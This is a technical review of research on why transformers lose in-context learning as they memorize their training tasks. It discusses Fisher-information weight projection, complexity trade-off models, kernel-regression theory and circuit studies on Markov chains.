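*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* is the most direct attempt so far to recover in-context learning from weights that have already lost some of it. Its method depends on how sensitive a network's output is to each change in its weights. The Fisher information matrix F measures this sensitivity. For a network that outputs a single number with normally distributed error, it is, up to a constant factor,

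F = average of g gᵀ over the data

where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. A small change Δθ in the weights changes the network's predictions by about

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

Each eigenvector of the matrix is a direction in the space of weights, and its eigenvalue gives the sensitivity in that direction. Suppose a network has two weights and is trained on 100 examples. The first weight affects the output on 99 of them and the second affects it only on the remaining one, each time with a gradient of 1. The eigenvalues are then 0.99 and 0.01. When directions are ranked by eigenvalue, one that affects a single example therefore falls near the bottom, well below those that affect many, even if it matters just as much for that example.

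The edit keeps the top k directions and removes the rest:

1. Compute F for one layer of the trained network.
2. Find its eigenvectors and sort them by eigenvalue.
3. Replace the layer's weights θ with Σ (u_j·θ) u_j, where the sum runs over the top k eigenvectors u_j.
4. Test the network again without any further training.

The researchers first tried this on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They had added 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels, which the network could learn only by memorizing. When they kept about 45 directions in the first layer, accuracy was close to its maximum on photographs but below 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, both accuracies rose together as they kept more directions, so no number of directions separated the two.

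A second experiment is closer to restoring a lost ability, because memorization had masked the right answers. The researchers gave 10% of the photographs a wrong label and trained the network until it had memorized those labels too. After the projection, the network gave the true labels of these photographs well above chance. Computing F only from correctly labelled photographs separated the two kinds of content more cleanly in one of the later layers, but this requires knowing in advance which labels are correct.

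### Recovering regression on new tasks

The regression transformer had three blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer, and 32-dimensional embeddings. It was trained on sequences of 20 pairs with five slopes per task. With few training tasks, its error on new tasks fell and then rose as it overfitted to the training tasks.

Projecting the second block's MLP onto its top directions reduced the error on new tasks again. The share of the loss that the edit recovered is

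(E_end − E_edited) / (E_end − E_best)

where E_end is the error on new tasks at the end of training, E_edited is the error after the projection, and E_best is the lowest error at any point in training. This share was roughly one half. The network also got worse at the tasks it had memorized. In the second block's attention layer, every projection made performance worse on both kinds of task.

The weight projection partly restores in-context learning without using weights from an earlier checkpoint or training on other data. This result also agrees with the selective weight decay experiments on Omniglot, where in-context learning faded less when weight decay was applied to the MLP layers, but not when it was applied to the attention layers.

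The size of the effect is less certain because of how the researchers found it. They applied the projection to all six layers, but only projecting the second block's MLP improved performance on new tasks. They also tried a range of values for k, and the paper gives no rule for choosing one in advance. "Roughly half" therefore seems to describe the best results across those values, measured on new tasks. Choosing the best of many settings and reporting its score on the same tasks tends to exaggerate the benefit.

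Selection is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because the experiment used 16 trained models and earlier work had already suggested that transformers memorize in their MLP layers. The comparison with early stopping is also fair in one respect, since finding the best moment to stop requires scores on new tasks too. Choosing the layer and k on one set of new tasks and measuring recovery on another would be a cleaner test, and an easy one, because experimenters can generate as many new tasks as they need.

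The researchers also do not prove that F should predict the effect of the edit. F describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the weights, but setting most directions to zero is a large change. The method treats each layer separately, so it ignores memorized content that depends on several layers at once.

The method is not limited to regression. The second attention layer of the two-layer Omniglot network has about 16,000 weights, so its Fisher matrix would have about 270 million entries and fit in roughly a gigabyte of memory. But that network has only attention layers, and the result for attention in the regression network suggests the method would help little there. The 12-layer Omniglot networks look like better candidates because they have MLP layers.

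### A trade-off between loss and complexity

How much an edit can recover depends on what remains in the weights after the fade, and the main explanations of the fade have different implications for this. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* borrows its explanation from Bayesian statistics. There, each solution has a cost that depends on the number of samples n:

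cost ≈ n × loss + λ log n

The quantity λ, the local learning coefficient, is roughly the number of parameters that the solution effectively uses. A solution with a lower cost has a higher probability. Since n grows faster than log n, a simple solution with a higher loss can come out ahead at first and later fall behind a complex solution with a lower loss. The switch happens when

n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in loss)

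If the memorizer's λ is higher by 10, the switch comes at about 9,100 samples when its loss is lower by 0.01, and at about 117,000 when its loss is lower by 0.001.

The researchers estimated λ by randomly perturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss increased. For networks that ended up memorizing, λ rose with the number of tasks. It passed the ridge regression value at about the number of tasks where the temporary ridge stage began to appear, as the explanation predicts. Above 32 tasks, however, λ stopped rising, which surprised the researchers and may mean those networks had memorized their tasks incompletely. Transformers learn by gradient descent, not Bayesian inference, so the formula is only an analogy for their training.

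This account compares two solutions but does not describe how a network gets from one to the other, so it gives no evidence about whether the old solution survives in the weights. It does imply that a network that had regained ridge regression should lose it again if training resumed on the same tasks, because the training data still favour the memorizer. The same should be true of the network with the projected MLP, since the edit worsened its performance on the training tasks and left an error for training to correct.

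Adding new tasks to the training data could make a recovery last longer. As the number of tasks grows, the memorizer's advantage in loss shrinks and its complexity rises. The formula still predicts that networks will eventually switch to the memorizer, but those trained on 362 or more tasks kept using ridge regression until the end of their runs. The researchers could not determine whether limited capacity, too little training or something else caused this.

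### A weighted average of two predictors

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* turns a similar trade-off into a formula for the network's predictions. It treats the output as a weighted average of the memorizer's prediction and that of the generalizing solution, which in regression is ridge regression. The memorizer's weight is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), with η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the memorizer's advantage in loss, and C is how much more complex the memorizer is. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity as the compressed size of the code and data it needs. The formula has three free constants to fit, including α and γ.

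The researchers fitted these constants to a sample of checkpoints from 11 training runs and then used the formula to predict the rest. In regression, the formula explained on average 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions. It also worked well on a classification task and on estimating the contents of an urn from the balls drawn so far.

The two predictors have equal weight when η = 0, which happens at

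N* = (C / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

The fade time therefore grows faster than C/ΔL. If α were 0.5, doubling that ratio would make the generalizing stage last four times as long. In the urn experiments, adding tasks delayed the fade disproportionately, though the last two observed transitions came even later than the formula predicted.

The formula describes a network's outputs, so it can't establish whether the network still contains the generalizing predictor. Taken literally, it is encouraging for recovery, because the generalizing predictor's weight never reaches zero (it is still 0.7% at η = 5) and restoring in-context learning would only require shifting the balance back. But once p is close to 1, that predictor contributes almost nothing to the output, and a network that had lost it completely would fit the formula about equally well. The fit also used sequences from the training tasks. The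 researchers leave predictions on new tasks, where a hidden ability would show, to later work.

### Generalization as unfinished memorization

In both of these accounts, two different solutions compete. Turnbull and Simon argue that this competition isn't necessary. In their model, the generalizing solution is approximately the memorizing solution without its finer detail, so a network passes through it while learning to memorize.

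In the example with two tasks, the memorizer's estimate of the slope at x = 1 is tanh(4y), an S-shaped curve that rises steeply from −1 to +1. If a model could learn only a straight line, ŵ = ay, the best value of a on the two training tasks would be the average of wy divided by the average of y², or 1/1.25 = 0.8. The line 0.8y is exactly ridge regression, and at y = 0.5 it gives 0.40 as before. A model limited to straight lines could not learn the curvature that memorizing adds, so it would generalize however long it trained on just two tasks.

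Turnbull and Simon worked out the general case for kernel regression, a method with fixed features in which training determines only how much each feature counts. Such a model learns simple parts of its target before complicated ones. On in-context regression, this happens in three stages:

1. The model learns the average of the training tasks and predicts from that alone.
2. It learns a term of the form (Σ y_i x_i)·x, where x is the last input. This term estimates the slopes from the context and works for any task.
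3. It learns terms of higher degree, which depend on finer statistics of the training tasks. These pull the estimate towards the nearest memorized task.

With L examples in the context and d slopes per task, the second stage takes about L²d²/2 sequences, or roughly 600 for seven examples and five slopes. The third stage takes far longer. In a separate experiment with fixed random features, the error on new tasks started to rise only after about ten million sequences.

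The theory also predicts that if memorizing depends on finer statistics, a network trained on only a few tasks should not memorize them as long as their simpler statistics are right. Turnbull and Simon tested this with four tasks in three dimensions that averaged to zero and varied equally in all directions. The fixed-feature network generalized almost perfectly and showed no sign of memorizing after a billion sequences.

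A fixed-feature model differs greatly from a transformer, so they also trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks. They kept the number of tasks constant and changed the tasks' fourth cumulant, which is zero for a normal distribution and measures one kind of deviation from it. With ordinary randomly drawn tasks, the networks approached ridge regression and then memorized. Reducing the fourth cumulant to 30% of its usual size delayed memorization, and reducing it to zero kept the network generalizing until the end of training. This is another way to prevent the fade, without adding tasks or penalizing the weights.

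The transformer experiment shows which statistics the networks used when memorizing, but it doesn't rule out separate circuits, one for the generalizing term and another for the finer detail. Turnbull and Simon show that a fade can occur without competing circuits, but not that this happens in transformers. Their theory also covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs. On Omniglot, the fade involves a change in what the first-layer heads attend to, which is harder to describe as added detail.

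This account is the most favourable of the three to recovery by editing. In the fixed-feature model, the term from the second stage remains in the final solution, so removing the later terms would restore the generalizing prediction without retraining. In a transformer, this would work only to the extent that the later detail occupies weights the generalizing term does not need. The half recovery from projecting the MLP is what one would expect if the two partly overlapped.

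The projection result does not settle which picture is right. The paper reporting it suggests that the memorizing components interfere with the generalizing ones and hide what the network can do, which assumes that both are present. Removing detail from a single solution would produce the same scores. Turnbull and Simon's method measures how strongly a learned function contains each of their terms. Applying it before and after the projection would show whether the edit removes the higher terms and leaves the second-stage term alone.

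### Markov chains, where the other layer survives

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* examined two-layer transformers trained on K fixed chains with ten states each. A network can predict the next state by memorizing the K tables of transition probabilities and identifying which chain produced the sequence. It can also estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. In the sequence A B C A B A C A, for instance, A has been followed twice by B and once by C, so B is the best guess for what comes next. Only the second method works on chains absent from training.

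For intermediate values of K, the networks learned to generalize and then gradually switched to memorizing. The attention patterns before and after the switch are the reverse of those in the two-layer Omniglot network, where the second layer survived.

| Network | Layer | Before the fade | After the fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | first | attends to the previous item | attends to the current item |
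| Omniglot | second | finds a match and copies its label | finds a stored match and copies its label |
| Markov chains | first | attends to the previous state | attends to the previous state |
| Markov chains | second | finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads what followed | averages over the whole sequence |

In the Markov-chain network, the memorizing circuit needs pairs of neighbouring states to identify the chain that produced the sequence, and the first layer continues to supply them. The second layer averages the information about these pairs into a single vector that identifies the chain, and the second MLP uses this vector to look up the stored probabilities. When the researchers replaced the vector from one chain with one from another, the network predicted the next state according to the other chain.

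Both cases fit the explanation that a network keeps the part of the circuit that its new strategy still uses. A network that has memorized the Omniglot labels no longer needs to pair drawings with labels, and one that has memorized the Markov chains no longer needs to search for earlier occurrences of the current state. The evidence for survival is weaker for Markov chains because it comes only from attention patterns and from tracing connections in the trained networks. The researchers did not swap layers between checkpoints to test whether the old and new first layers are interchangeable.

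Removing memorized content from the second MLP would probably not be enough to revive in-context learning in this network. Its second attention layer no longer looks for matches, so the MLP would have to read the transition probabilities from the averaged vector. The researchers show that a network can generalize this way, but only if the vector is large enough to hold about 100 probabilities, and theirs had 64 dimensions. They also found that the vectors in the memorizing networks encoded which chain was likely rather than the probabilities observed in the sequence. In regression with five slopes per task, Σ y_i x_i consists of only five numbers, which fit easily into a 32-dimensional embedding. This may be one reason editing an MLP helped there.

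### Two thresholds for the number of chains

The fade occurs only between two values of K. Below the lower one, about 94 chains, the network memorizes before the generalizing circuit has formed, so there is no ability to lose. Near this threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either formed the circuit early or not at all. The researchers confirmed that the relative speed of the two processes decides the outcome by changing how fast each one happens. Slowing the learning of attention to the previous state roughly doubled the threshold, and telling the network which chain it was seeing, which makes memorizing faster, raised it about tenfold.

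Above the second threshold, which they put at about 7,000 chains, the network should keep generalizing however long it trains. They estimated this from how long the generalizing stage lasts, which grows roughly as

1 / (7,000 − K)²

By this formula, the stage lasts about four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 144 times as long with 6,500. A second estimate of the threshold, based on the share of chains the networks memorized, gave about 5,000. Both estimates are extrapolations, so the threshold's existence is itself a hypothesis, though two different measurements support it.

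The likely cause is limited capacity, which may explain why the regression networks trained on many tasks never moved away from ridge regression. In a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, removing one hidden layer from the MLP that looks up the probabilities lowered the threshold about tenfold, while the depth of the MLP that encodes the pairs had little effect. Under the weighted-average formula, which has no such limit, the fade comes later and later as tasks are added, and disappears only if the memorizer loses its advantage in loss.

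These thresholds apply to one architecture and one kind of data, but they indicate a sensible range for the number of Markov chains in a revival experiment. With fewer than about 94 chains, there is no in-context learning to revive, and with several thousand, the fade would take too long to observe.

The paper's theory of how the generalizing circuit forms also bears on how fast such a network might relearn. In a simplified transformer, δ is the strength of the first layer's attention to the previous state, and β is the strength of the matching in the second layer. Close to the start of training, the push on β is proportional to

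(1 + δ) log N / N

where N is now the length of the sequence. A new network starts with δ = 0. A faded network still attends to the previous state, so δ is already large, and matching should develop faster if the network trains on new chains that it can't have memorized. The formula holds only for small values of β and δ and leaves out the memorizing circuit, so it predicts the direction of the difference and not its size. The researchers did not retrain a faded network to test it.
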